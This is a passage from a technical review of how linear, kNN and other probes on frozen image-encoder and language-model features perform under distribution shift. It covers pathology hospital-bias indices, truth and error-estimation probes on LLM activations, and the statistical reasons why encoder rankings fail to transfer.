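Using several encoders did not solve the problem either. Among 263 positives that were discordant under most of the 11 encoders, a single head missed 42.6% on average and a majority vote missed 41.8%. Labelling an image positive if any head classified it as positive reduced the miss rate to 4.9%, but also flagged 88% of the negatives.

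D describes only the geometry of the frozen representations, because it compares each image with others from the same site and view. The test of mixed neighbour labels did involve a shift, since the heads and neighbours came from one hospital's dataset and the test images came from several sites. No experiment measured whether an encoder with a low D at one hospital keeps its accuracy at another.

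### Disease or hospital

Pathology researchers have used neighbours to study hospital differences more directly. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (early 2025) tested ten encoders with the Robustness Index, which divides how often an image's 50 nearest neighbours share its cancer type by how often they share its hospital. Only Virchow2 scored above 1. In *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025) then built the PathoROB benchmark, with 20 encoders, 28 classes and images from 34 medical centres.

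PathoROB's index uses only two kinds of neighbour. For a tumour image from hospital A, these are tumour images from other hospitals and normal images from hospital A. The index is

RI = (same disease, other hospital) / (same disease, other hospital + other disease, same hospital),

with both counts added up over all images. Neighbours that share both disease and hospital, or neither, do not count, since their closeness could not show which of the two matters more. An index near 1 means that disease dominates, and one near 0 means that the hospital does. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), the 20 encoders scored between 0.463 and 0.877.

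The density problem can also affect this index. With C disease classes, H hospitals and equally many images in every combination, an uninformative encoder would have an index of about (H − 1)/(H + C − 2). This is 0.5 for two classes and two hospitals, but 0.8 for two classes and five hospitals. Scores from datasets with different designs are therefore not directly comparable.

Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) point out in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* that the index also scored different encoders on different Camelyon lymph-node images. It used 11 neighbours, and most images had no neighbour of either useful kind among them, so only 10% to 46% of images contributed, depending on the encoder.

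Their alternative, CRoMa, searches outward from each image until it has five neighbours of each kind. If d_SO is the average distance to images with the same disease from other hospitals, and d_OS the average distance to images with another disease from the same hospital, the score is

(d_OS − d_SO) / (d_OS + d_SO).

For example, distances of 0.3 and 0.2 give 0.2. Every image now has a score, but a kind with more images still has an advantage, as in the example with 900 negatives. The table shows results on Camelyon. The kNN columns give balanced accuracy, which is accuracy averaged over the classes.

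| Encoder | Disease, kNN | Hospital, kNN | RI | Median CRoMa | Images at or below 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 0.988 | 0.957 | 0.806 | 0.20 | 12.9% |
| CONCH | 0.971 | 0.954 | 0.662 | 0.20 | 22.5% |
| UNI | 0.982 | 0.999 | 0.108 | −0.03 | 65.1% |
| Hibou-L | 0.971 | 1.000 | 0.013 | −0.44 | 99.3% |
| DINOv2-B | 0.919 | 0.912 | 0.561 | 0.05 | 34.5% |

CONCH and Hibou-L recognise tumours equally well but organise their features differently. With Hibou-L, almost every image is closer to images of the other class from its own hospital than to images of its own class from elsewhere. Its kNN accuracy is still high because the bank of labelled images contains both classes from each hospital, so an image's nearest neighbours usually share both its class and its hospital. A user who tested the encoder only on hospitals represented in the bank would not notice the difference.

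Neither a good index nor a small drop in accuracy implies that an encoder is good at the task. The general-purpose DINOv2-B had the lowest disease accuracy of all the encoders, but its median CRoMa was higher than that of 11 of the 20 pathology encoders.

### Comparisons with linear probes

Grisi and colleagues tested whether CRoMa predicts how much performance linear probes lose when disease and hospital are correlated in the training data. They fitted probes on training sets in which the two ranged from unrelated to perfectly correlated, and measured the share of above-chance performance lost. On new images from the same hospitals, probes on encoders with a higher median CRoMa lost less, with correlations of 0.88, 0.93 and 0.93 on three datasets. The original index did about as well, at 0.86 to 0.92. On images from hospitals or cohorts absent from the training data, CRoMa's correlations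 were lower, at 0.64, 0.85 and 0.77.

These tests use shifted data, but they measure the loss caused by a shortcut that the researchers built into the training set. They do not show that the encoder with the highest CRoMa would be the most accurate at a new hospital when the source data contain no such shortcut.

The accuracy of kNN at identifying the hospital is a simpler measurement that would have ranked the encoders almost as well as median CRoMa on Camelyon, where the two had a correlation of −0.94. In the blood-cell study, a similar measurement did not predict the loss under shift, probably because every encoder scored close to 100%. Linear probes can also easily identify which hospital a tissue image came from. BIFOLD, a Berlin institute that helped to develop PathoROB, reports accuracies of 88% to 98%. It also describes a probe-like failure in which a model labelled clearly malignant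 tissue as normal because it had associated the hospital with healthy samples.

Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, ran a similar test on whole slides with six encoders. Their heads are more complex than linear probes because they first learn how to combine the features of many image patches. CONCH and KEEP had the best Robustness Index, and KAIKO and H-Optimus-1 the worst. CONCH and KEEP also had the highest accuracy, and the other two the lowest, with both types of head when averaged over four datasets and all strengths of the shortcut. Results on single datasets were less consistent, and on CAMELYON16 KEEP had the lowest score of the six with one type of head. The test slides came from the same two hospitals as the training slides, so the test changed the correlation between disease and hospital but didn't measure transfer to a new hospital.

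Carretero and colleagues also tried ComBat, which removes each hospital's average and scale from the features. It lowered the score in 34 of 48 combinations of encoder, head and dataset. Removing information about the hospital can evidently also remove useful information about the disease.

*THUNDER*, a 2025 pathology benchmark with 16 datasets, runs both kNN and linear probes on 12 classification datasets. The two methods showed similar performance trends, and encoders such as UNI2-h and Virchow2 did well with both. With the features already stored, kNN took an average of 37 minutes per dataset on 32 CPUs, while linear probing with calibration tests took 3 hours 21 minutes on a GPU.

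*THUNDER* also measures how many nearest neighbours two encoders share for the same image. This needs no labels, but it shows only whether the encoders organise images alike, so two encoders that both group images by hospital could share many neighbours. *THUNDER*'s robustness tests use deliberately altered pixels, and it has no index that compares grouping by disease with grouping by hospital. Its comparison of kNN and linear probes therefore mainly concerns frozen features on each dataset, although the standard split of Camelyon17 does hold out a hospital.

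### Distances from half of the features

A measure can also use distances without labels. Raju (2026), in *Geometric Stability*, splits an encoder's features at random into two halves, calculates the cosine distance between every pair of images with each half, and takes the Spearman correlation between the two lists of distances. The stability score is the average over 30 splits. A score near 1 means either half of the features is enough to tell which images are similar.

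Raju tested 170 vision models on six ordinary image datasets. He fitted logistic probes on 100 random halves of each model's features and measured how much their accuracy varied. Probe accuracy varied less for more stable models on some datasets, with a correlation of −0.69 on EuroSAT satellite images, but it varied more on Flowers-102, where the correlation was +0.38.

LogME was more consistently associated with probe variability than stability was. It scores how well a linear model on the features explains the labels, averaging over many possible weights instead of fitting one set. With stability held constant, higher LogME was associated with less variable probes on all six datasets, with partial correlations between −0.51 and −0.94. With LogME held constant, higher stability was associated with less variable probes on five of the six. On Flowers-102, DINOv2 had the lowest stability of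 36 model families but the highest LogME and the least variable probes.

Some of LogME's advantage may come from a ceiling effect. If features explain the labels so well that every half gives nearly perfect accuracy, the accuracies cannot vary much.

Stability also depends on how the feature space is rotated, which does not affect ordinary probes. Rotation leaves every distance between complete vectors unchanged, so Euclidean or cosine kNN and centroid probes give the same answers, as does a linear probe with a penalty on squared weights. In one of Raju's demonstrations, a rotation reduced stability from 0.903 to nearly zero. Stability therefore matters mainly to people who use only some of the features.

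The experiments with random halves used clean images, but Raju also tested whether more stable models had smaller falls in LogME on severely corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100 there was no clear relation (−0.03), and on CIFAR-10 the more stable models had slightly larger falls (+0.26). He recalculated LogME with the labels of the corrupted images, so these falls are closer to the loss with a target-fitted head than to the loss with an existing classifier. He did not test whether LogME on clean images predicts accuracy on corrupted ones.

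## Which probes hold up on language-model activations?

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a vector for each token at every layer. These vectors, called hidden states or activations, usually have several thousand entries. To probe for a property such as truth, a researcher runs labelled statements through the model, stores the hidden state of one token at one layer (or an average over several tokens), and fits a classifier to the stored vectors. Here the language model is the encoder, and its hidden states are the frozen representation.

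Researchers also use such probes to estimate how likely the model's own answer is to be wrong, with correctness scores for its earlier answers as labels. In both cases, "shift" means that the text changes. The target statements may concern a new topic, contain the word "not", or be in French. The source data may also come from summaries and the target data from question answering.

### Difference of means and logistic regression

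Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, fitted probes to LLaMA-2 models of three sizes, using simple statements about cities, numbers and Spanish words. To decide which token to probe, they copied single hidden states from a run on a true statement into a run on a false one and measured how much the model's true-or-false answer shifted. Replacing the hidden states at the end of the statement, including the one at the full stop, had a large effect, so they fitted their probes there.

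Their difference-of-means probe, which they call a mass-mean probe, uses the direction from the average false statement to the average true one:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻, p(true | x) = σ(θ·x),

where σ is the logistic function. This is the centroid probe for two classes, except that they centre the data and leave out the constant. For test statements from the same dataset as the training data, they replace θ·x with θ·Σ⁻¹x, where Σ is the covariance within the classes, which turns the probe into linear discriminant analysis. For all other datasets they use the plain version. If they centred each test set on its own mean, as they did for their plots, the scores under shift also relied on unlabelled target data.

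Marks and Tegmark argue that logistic regression can miss the direction in which the model represents truth. Suppose a hidden state has two entries, (t + f, f), where t is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and f is an unrelated property that is either 0.5 or −0.5. The difference of means points along (1, 0), the direction in which the hidden state changes with t. Unpenalised logistic regression converges to the direction (1, −1), because subtracting the second entry cancels f and gives the widest margin. Both probes classify every source statement correctly.

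Which probe does better on new data depends on what shifts, as in the earlier example with nucleus shape and stain colour. If f grows to ±1.5, the difference-of-means probe misclassifies half the statements and logistic regression misclassifies none. If f disappears and something else moves the second entry by ±1.5, the results are reversed.

In the experiments, difference-of-means probes were less accurate on other datasets than logistic regression for the model with 7 billion parameters, and about as accurate for the models with 13 and 70 billion. The training data often mattered more than the choice of probe. Adding negated statements to the city data improved transfer, mostly because the probes then did better on negated statements about Spanish words. A probe trained only on affirmative statements can rely on how probable the text is instead of whether it is true. For the largest model,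 the correlation between truth and probability was 0.85 for statements about cities but −0.63 for their negations.

Marks and Tegmark report that the difference of means has an advantage over logistic regression in changing the model's output. They added each probe's direction to the hidden states of false statements, or subtracted it from those of true ones, and measured how far the model's output shifted between "true" and "false". A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model treated false statements like true ones, or the reverse. Averaged over four training sets of true and false statements and both interventions, the difference of means scored 0.72 and logistic regression 0.24 on the 13-billion-parameter model. On the 70-billion-parameter model, the averages were much closer, at 0.83 and 0.79.

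Part of this gap may come from the size of the push. Each direction was made just long enough to turn the average false statement into the average true one according to its own probe. The difference-of-means push therefore covers the whole distance between the two averages, while the logistic-regression push covers only the part of that distance along the probe's direction, so it is never longer and can be much shorter. A direction can also strongly affect the output without classifying truth accurately. A difference-of-means direction trained to separate probable from improbable text scored 0.70 and 0.54 on the 13-billion-parameter model, although it was a poor classifier of truth.

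The difference of means is still used. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) fits it alongside a linear support vector machine, logistic regression and an MLP. But two larger comparisons from 2025 and 2026, described below, leave it out, so there seems to be little recent evidence that it is more accurate than other probes under shift.

### Probes on sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder converts a hidden state into a much longer vector whose entries, called latents, are mostly zero. Ideally, each latent stands for one recognisable concept, such as a mention of living rooms. A probe that uses a few such concepts might depend less on accidental features of the source data. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on 113 two-class tasks, mainly with the language model Gemma-2-9B. Their autoencoder probe is a logistic regression on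 the latents whose averages differ most between the two classes. They compared it with five probes on the ordinary hidden states: logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, kNN, boosted decision trees and an MLP.

Without a distribution shift, logistic regression on hidden states was most often the best of the five ordinary probes. The autoencoder probes beat the ordinary ones on only 2.2% of the datasets.

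Kantamneni and colleagues tested covariate shift on eight tasks. Three changed the language, three altered names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters, and two were harder versions of a grammar task and an entailment task from an existing benchmark. They compared only logistic regression and one autoencoder probe, because source validation data were no longer a fair basis for choosing among many probes. Logistic regression did better overall. They did not test kNN, decision trees or the MLP under these shifts.

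One task was to detect the phrase "living room" in a sentence. A single latent had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences and 0.64 on French ones, and it did not respond to the French phrase at all. The concept that the latent represents was therefore narrower than its description, "mentions of living rooms". Removing latents that another language model judged irrelevant improved AUROC under shift by 0.024 and 0.052 on two tasks, far less than the shift had cost. (On a third task, the paper prints an increase of 0.077 but concludes that the probe needed all its latents, which implies a decrease.)

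Logistic regression can also learn shortcuts from hidden states. In a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT, the machine-written texts ended in a full stop more often. Kantamneni and colleagues fitted a probe to the last token of each text, where this shortcut is easiest to use. When they ran the probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text, it responded most strongly to punctuation.

### Estimating the model's own errors

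Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained over 2,000 probes to predict how correct a model's answers are, mainly with Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Every probe in the main comparison had 1,800 training examples, but the examples came from different places:

- **In-distribution:** the same dataset as the test examples.
- **Leave-one-out:** 200 examples from each of nine other datasets, covering both question answering and summarisation.
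- **One same-task dataset:** for example, medical questions when the test consists of quiz questions.
- **Several different-task datasets:** for example, three summarisation datasets when the test is question answering.
- **One different-task dataset:** for example, only summaries of dialogues.

Their score, the prediction-rejection ratio, measures how much the remaining answers improve as one discards the answers that the probe rates least reliable. If A is the area under the curve of average correctness during this process, the ratio is

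(A_probe − A_random) / (A_perfect − A_random).

A perfect ordering scores 1, a random one scores 0, and a worse-than-random one scores below 0. The table gives results for Llama on three datasets with short answers.

| Probe | In-distribution | Leave-one-out | One same-task | Several different-task | One different-task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, middle layer | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
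| MLP, last layer | 0.54 | 0.26 | −0.12 | −0.14 | 0.18 |
| Small transformer on attention and token probabilities | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Distance from training examples (SATMD) | 0.30 | 0.35 | −0.15 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Probability of the answer, no training | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The MLP on the middle layer and the small transformer tie in-distribution, but the MLP is far ahead in the leave-one-out test. In-distribution scores were a poor guide to which probes would do well on a different task. Across the seven supervised probes, the Spearman correlation between the published in-distribution scores and those after training on several different-task datasets is −0.06 on Llama and −0.29 on Gemma. For the leave-one-out scores, the correlation with in-distribution scores is 0.24 on Llama and 0.73 on Gemma. Seven probes are too few to distinguish any of these correlations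 from zero.

The MLP's lead is also less clear on Gemma. When trained on one dataset from a different task, it scored 0.21, while a variant of the distance-based probe scored 0.34. Most results come from one random seed, and scores on single datasets vary a lot with the seed. On science questions after a change of task, the last-layer MLP scored −0.33 with one seed but averaged −0.02 over five.

In these short-answer tests, the probability the model assigned to its own answer did better under shift than any purely supervised probe. Stacey and colleagues therefore propose a hybrid that relies more on this probability as a test example gets further from the training data. On Llama, the hybrid scored 0.66 in-distribution, better than either component, and 0.61 in the leave-one-out test. In the three harder settings it scored 0.57, the same as the probability alone.

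### Layers, tokens and ways of fitting

As with image encoders, the last layer was rarely the best place to probe under shift. Stacey and colleagues fitted MLPs at different layers of six language models. The table gives the average scores on two short-answer datasets and one long-answer dataset.

| Layer | In-distribution | Leave-one-out | Different task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 layers before the middle | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
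| 4 layers before the middle | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Middle | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| 8 layers after the middle | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Last | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

In-distribution scores are enough to rule out the earliest layer, but they barely differ between the middle and last layers. When the task changed, the middle layer scored four times as high as the last. Qwen-2.5-3B-IT was an exception, since its best results came eight layers after the middle.

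Averaging the hidden states over all tokens of the answer also helped after a change of task. Across the six models, it scored 0.20, compared with 0.08 for the answer's last token, although the two were almost equal in-distribution (0.59 and 0.57). With the architecture fixed, middle-layer hidden states and attention features scored similarly in the leave-one-out test (0.29 and 0.28), but after a change of task the hidden states scored higher (0.25 compared with 0.13).

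More complex probes helped little, but the method used to fit a linear probe made a large difference. These scores are averages across Llama and Gemma, using middle-layer hidden states.

| Probe | In-distribution | Leave-one-out | Different task |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Linear, gradient descent | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Linear, exact least squares on principal components | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
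| Linear, exact solution with ridge penalty | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Linear, exact least squares | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.05 |

Exact least squares probably does badly because both models have more features than there are training examples, so the probe can reproduce all 1,800 training scores, including their noise. Gradient descent that stops after a limited number of steps works somewhat like a penalty. Linear probes may therefore seem fragile on language-model activations because of how they were fitted.

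The information seems to remain in the activations after the shift, as in many of the refitting experiments on images. Stacey and colleagues note that linear probes still work well when trained and tested on each distribution separately.

The measure of correctness can also change the conclusion, especially for long answers. AlignScore automatically measures an answer's factual consistency with a reference answer. On biomedical questions, Llama's middle-layer MLP probe scored 0.39 in-distribution and 0.04 in the leave-one-out test when AlignScore was used for both training labels and evaluation. When GPT-5's grades were used for both, the scores were 0.69 and 0.31. A probe trained on GPT-5's grades but evaluated with AlignScore scored −0.08 even in-distribution. The two measures evidently depend on different qualities of long answers, so switching between them changes the training labels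 as well as the evaluation.

### Mahalanobis cosine similarity

To predict transfer, Ying and colleagues compare a source-fitted direction u with a target-fitted reference direction v. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the target activations, their measure, the Mahalanobis cosine similarity, is

MCS(u, v) = uᵀΣv / (√(uᵀΣu) · √(vᵀΣv)).

Without Σ, the MCS would be the ordinary cosine. With Σ, it is the correlation between the two probes' scores on target data, because the numerator is the covariance of the scores and the denominator is the product of their standard deviations. If two uncorrelated features have variances of 100 and 1, probes with directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) have an ordinary cosine of 0 but an MCS of 99/101, or about 0.98, because the first feature largely determines both scores.

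Ying and colleagues fitted logistic-regression probes on 24 datasets about truthfulness, gender and general language tasks, and tested each probe on the other datasets in its group. Across eight combinations of model, layer and subject, a linear fit on the MCS explained between 93.5% and 99.4% of the variance in target AUROC, compared with 6% to 72% for the ordinary cosine. When the MCS used only the variance of each feature and ignored the correlations between features, the explained variance on the general language tasks fell from 93.6% to 0.2%.

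The theory explains why the relation is nearly straight. Let s be the difference between the two classes' average scores on target data, divided by the spread of scores within a class. With balanced classes and Gaussian scores, the source probe's AUROC is Φ(s/√2). If the reference probe v separates the target classes almost perfectly, the MCS is

s / √(4 + s²).

MCS and AUROC both flatten as s grows, similarly enough that plotting AUROC against MCS gives a nearly straight line. MCS values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 correspond to AUROCs of 0.61, 0.79 and 0.97, close to the line 0.5 + 0.56 · MCS.

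This derivation makes the result less surprising, because when the reference probe separates the classes perfectly, its score is effectively the label. The MCS is then the correlation between the source probe's scores and the target labels, which is bound to be closely related to AUROC. The reference probe needs labelled target data, which could be used to test the source probe directly. The MCS is more useful for explaining why two probes with very different weights behave alike on one dataset. Ying and colleagues suggest that an unsupervised reference probe might eventually remove the need for labels.

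The method explained less of the variance with a difference-of-means reference (79%, compared with 98%), but this does not show that difference-of-means probes transfer less well. In simulations with unbalanced classes, a single line explained 84% of the variance.

### Ranking probes and ranking models

These studies mostly keep the language model fixed and compare probes, layers or directions, whereas the blood-cell and ImageNet studies kept the probe fixed and compared encoders. A probe can be the most accurate on a new task for one language model and still poorly predict which of several models will do best on that task.

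The layer experiment by Stacey and colleagues comes closest to a comparison of encoders, because it applies the same MLP to six models. These are the scores at the middle layer.

| Model | In-distribution | Leave-one-out | Different task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-IT | 0.64 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B-IT | 0.61 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
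| OLMo-2-7B | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The models' in-distribution ranking has a correlation of −0.09 with their leave-one-out ranking and −0.54 with their ranking after a change of task. The two models with the highest in-distribution scores, both tuned to follow instructions, did worst after a change of task. Six models are too few for a firm conclusion, and the ranking depends on which layer is probed. Probing Qwen eight layers later raises its leave-one-out score to 0.34, which would move it from last place to third.

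The labels also differ between models, because each probe predicts whether its own model's answers are correct. A model whose errors are easy to detect will rank high even if its hidden states would be less useful for other tasks. Using statements with fixed truth values avoids this problem by giving every model the same labels. To find out which probe ranks language models best, researchers could fit several kinds of probe to many models on such statements and compare each probe's source ranking with the target ranking.

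## When do probe rankings fail?

Some probe rankings fail because the source scores are too close together, or there are too few encoders, to establish an order. More data would solve that problem. Other rankings fail because the order is different on target data, in which case a larger source test set makes the wrong order look more certain.

### Saturated source scores

In the blood-cell study, the 15 encoders' linear-probe scores on source data range from 0.980 to 0.997, so the average gap between neighbours in the ranking is 0.017/14, or about 0.0012. An accuracy of 99% on 2,000 test images has a standard error of √(0.99 × 0.01 / 2,000), or about 0.0022. The choice of test images can therefore change a score by more than the average gap.

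When comparing two encoders, the relevant error is that of the difference between their scores, which is smaller when they misclassify more of the same images. Suppose each misclassifies 20 of 2,000 images. If they share 15 of these errors, they differ on only ten images, and the standard error of the difference is √10/2,000, or 0.0016. If they share no more errors than expected by chance, they differ on about 40 images, and the standard error is 0.0031.

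A paired bootstrap accounts for the shared errors. It resamples the test images with replacement, scores both encoders on the same sample, records the difference, and repeats this thousands of times. Sharma and Tapadiva used 4,000 resamples of 3,816 MLL23 images. RedDino's lead over DinoBloom-S was 0.033 (95% interval 0.017 to 0.049). The difference between two pathology encoders, Lunit-DINO and Phikon, was 0.200 (0.184 to 0.215). Checking whether the encoders' separate intervals overlap is a poor substitute, because each includes variation that affects both encoders equally.

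These differences on target data are large enough to measure, but most of those on source data are too small. If two encoders differ by 0.0012 in accuracy, and one is right and the other wrong on 0.5% of images, the gap needs about 14,000 test images to reach twice its standard error. Acevedo has only 10,298 images of the five cell types, including those used to fit the probe.

Sampling error explains little of the low correlation between source and MLL23 scores. The 15 source scores have a standard deviation of 0.006, more than three times the standard error on the roughly 3,100 source test images, so this noise would lower a correlation by only about 5%. However, much of that spread comes from BiomedCLIP, ResNet-50 and CLIP-B/16, which score 0.980 or 0.981 on the source and rank 11th, 13th and 15th on MLL23. Without these three, the Spearman correlation calculated from the published, rounded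 scores falls from 0.28 to about −0.20. The source ranking helped identify some weak encoders but did not usefully order the other 12.

Saturation also makes effective robustness uninformative. When all the encoders have nearly the same source accuracy, the spread is too small to fit a line. Sharma and Tapadiva found that the distances from the line reproduced the target ranking.

A user can check for saturation by computing a paired confidence interval on the source data for the difference in probe score between the top encoder and each of the others. If the interval includes zero, the user can treat that encoder as tied with the top one. Labelled images from a second source hospital are then a better way to choose among the tied encoders than tiny differences in their probe scores.

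### Few encoders, many of them related

A rank correlation has its own sampling error because it is computed from a small sample of encoders. With n encoders, an approximate 95% interval comes from converting ρ to ½ ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)), adding and subtracting 1.96/√(n − 3), and converting back. For one source-target pair with 15 encoders, the interval is −0.08 to 0.78 for ρ = 0.45 and 0.21 to 0.87 for ρ = 0.65.

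Those two values are the medians for the linear probe and 1-NN in the blood-cell study. On a single pair of datasets, a difference this size could easily be chance. If each probe were tested on its own independent set of encoders, the difference would be significant only with about 95 encoders per probe. Testing both probes on the same encoders should reduce that number, by an amount that depends on how similarly the probes rank the encoders.

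1-NN had the higher correlation in ten of the twelve pairs. If the pairs were independent, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would happen by chance about 4% of the time. But the pairs reuse the same 15 encoders and four datasets, so the evidence is weaker than that.

The 15 encoders are also not independent. They include three sizes of DinoBloom, three of DINOv2 and two of CLIP, and RedDino is based on DINOv2. Encoders with the same architecture and similar pretraining data may well do better or worse together on a new scanner. Counting each of about ten families as one observation would widen the interval for ρ = 0.45 to roughly −0.25 to 0.84.

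A simple check is to recompute the correlation, leaving out one encoder or family at a time. Removing Phikon raises the correlation between the published Acevedo and MLL23 scores from 0.28 to 0.44, and removing the DinoBloom family raises it to 0.37. The increase from removing Phikon is about as large as the difference between the correlations reported for MLL23 and Raabin, so a single encoder could account for that difference.

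To compare two probes, one can resample whole families of encoders, keeping both probes' scores for each encoder together, and calculate the difference in ρ each time. Sharma and Tapadiva use a similar approach to test their feature-correction method. They average the measurements for each of 18 combinations of target dataset and class mix, then resample those averages, because measurements within a combination depend on one another. The combinations come from only three datasets, so the resulting interval is probably still too narrow for predicting results at a new hospital.

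Resampling images can show that RedDino beats DinoBloom-L on images like those in MLL23, but not that it would do so on images from a new scanner.

### A different class mix

The earlier neutrophil example showed that a change in class mix can reverse a ranking by accuracy. This effect depends on the metric and the probes' thresholds, as a two-class example shows. Suppose a probe on encoder A recognises 95% of one class and 60% of the other, while a probe on encoder B recognises 80% of each. In the table, the class that A recognises well becomes more common.

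| Share of that class | Accuracy, A | Accuracy, B | Macro-F1, A | Macro-F1, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 77.5% | 80% | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| 80% | 88% | 80% | 0.80 | 0.74 |

B is more accurate when the classes are balanced, while A is more accurate at 80:20. They tie when the larger class makes up 57% of the data. The macro-F1 ranking also reverses, even though macro-F1 gives both classes equal weight. The balanced accuracy ranking does not, because balanced accuracy is the average of the two recalls and doesn't depend on the class mix. B would score higher on it even at a hospital where A makes fewer mistakes.

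The reversal may be due more to the probes' thresholds than to the encoders. If each probe's scores are Gaussian with the same spread in both classes, the recalls imply that the class means are 1.90 standard deviations apart for A and 1.68 for B, so A separates the classes better. Moving A's threshold to the midpoint between its class means would give it a recall of about 83% in both classes, and it would then beat B on the balanced data too. Under these assumptions, the encoder with the larger separation ranks higher at every class mix if each probe's threshold is tuned to that mix.

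If a paper publishes the recall for each class, readers can multiply each recall by that class's share at their hospital, add the products, and see whether the ranking changes over a plausible range of class mixes. The recalls need to come from the new scanner, because a scanner change can alter them, as it did for lymphocytes in the blood-cell study. Methods that rank encoders without target labels also need to be tested over a range of class mixes, since the entropy score in that study worked only on balanced samples.

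### Source and target accuracy in opposition

The accuracy line behind effective robustness assumes that models with higher source accuracy also have higher target accuracy. A simulation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows that this relation can reverse. The label depends on shape, which predicts it with about 85% accuracy. A colour feature agrees with the label with probability p in the source data and 1 − p in the target data. As p increases from 0.5 to 0.98, an ordinary classifier's source accuracy rises towards 99% and its target accuracy falls to 14%. A classifier that uses only shape stays near 85% on both. By the same logic, an encoder that makes colour easy for a probe to read could rank first on the source and last on the target.

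The effect is smaller, but still clear, when the correlation disappears instead of reversing. *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) describes a test with photographs of buses and trucks. Strengthening the link between colour and vehicle type from 0.75 to 0.9 raised truck accuracy by 4.2% on similarly biased data but lowered the detection score on unbiased data by 21%.

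In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found that among linear heads fitted to the same frozen features, those with higher source accuracy tended to have lower target accuracy. They used ten DenseNet-121 networks trained on Camelyon17, a dataset of lymph-node images, which differed only in their random seed. They froze all but the last layer of each network and refitted that layer for one to ten epochs, with ten random seeds. The inverse relation held within nearly every network.

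The source accuracies of these heads spanned a narrow range. To widen it, Teney and colleagues also trained groups of 24 heads with an extra loss that pushes the heads in a group to rely on different features. Target accuracy then rose with source accuracy up to a point and fell beyond it. Teney and colleagues also found inverse relations of varying strength between source and target accuracy on four of five other datasets, including Waterbirds.

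They also explain why earlier surveys missed the pattern. When they plotted only the heads trained for ten epochs, with all ten networks together, the points formed a vertical line because source accuracy was almost constant while target accuracy varied widely. Discarding models with less than the best source accuracy before plotting leaves at most such a line. The results for the 12 closely matched encoders in the blood-cell study look similar.

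These results compare probes on one encoder at a time, so they are more useful for deciding when to stop training a probe, or how strongly to regularise it, than for choosing an encoder. The stopping point could still affect a ranking of encoders, because a fixed number of epochs may stop one encoder's probe before it reaches its best target accuracy and another's after.

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, identify another cause, which is training a classifier until it reproduces incorrect labels. They fine-tuned over 400 networks on satellite images in which region and label were correlated, with and without added label errors:

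- Without label errors, source and target accuracy were positively correlated.
- With label errors and a training accuracy of 100%, they were inversely correlated.
- With label errors but a training accuracy below 100%, because of early stopping, regularisation or smaller networks, they were again positively correlated, though less strongly than without errors.

When some labels are wrong, a classifier that must fit every label has to put weight on features unrelated to the task, because useful features can't fit the wrong labels. Suppose a classifier gives weight 1 to a useful feature that is +1 or −1, and weight 0.05 to each of 100 unrelated features that have mean 0 and variance 1. The unrelated features add noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, and source accuracy is 97.7%. If a new scanner lowers each unrelated feature by 0.3, every score falls by 1.5. The positive class's average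 score drops from 1 to −0.5, and its recall drops to 16%. With only 20 unrelated features, every score would fall by 0.3 and recall would still be 99.9%.

The shift causes this damage only when it opposes the weights. If the scanner raised some of the 100 features and lowered others at random, the changes would mostly cancel. Sanyal and colleagues prove a lower bound on the target error when the weights on useless features are not too small, the average shift opposes those weights, and many inputs lie near the decision boundary.

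More data of the same quality can make transfer worse. In one simulation with one useful and 299 useless features, a larger noisy dataset raised the source accuracy of a penalised logistic regression but lowered its target accuracy. The number of wrong labels grew with the dataset, and the classifier put weight on more of the useless features.

The two papers disagree about whether a reversal requires label errors. Sanyal and colleagues found that spurious correlations without label errors were not enough to reverse the relation in their image experiments, whereas Teney and colleagues found reversals without adding any errors. Teney and colleagues' datasets may already have contained wrong labels, or their spurious features may have been more misleading on the target. In their theoretical example, a spurious feature alone causes a reversal if its reliability changes enough between source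 and target.

A probe's training accuracy can help show whether it has memorised label errors. If experts re-read a sample of the source data and disagree with 3% of the labels, a probe that fits 99% of the training labels is probably reproducing some of the mistakes. Memorised errors are unlikely to be the main problem in the blood-cell study, because rankings transferred better with a weak penalty than with a strong one. Testing several penalties and stopping points on a hospital left out of the source data is a more direct check for shortcuts. If source accuracy rises while accuracy at that hospital falls, the source ranking is unreliable.

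### Severity of the shift

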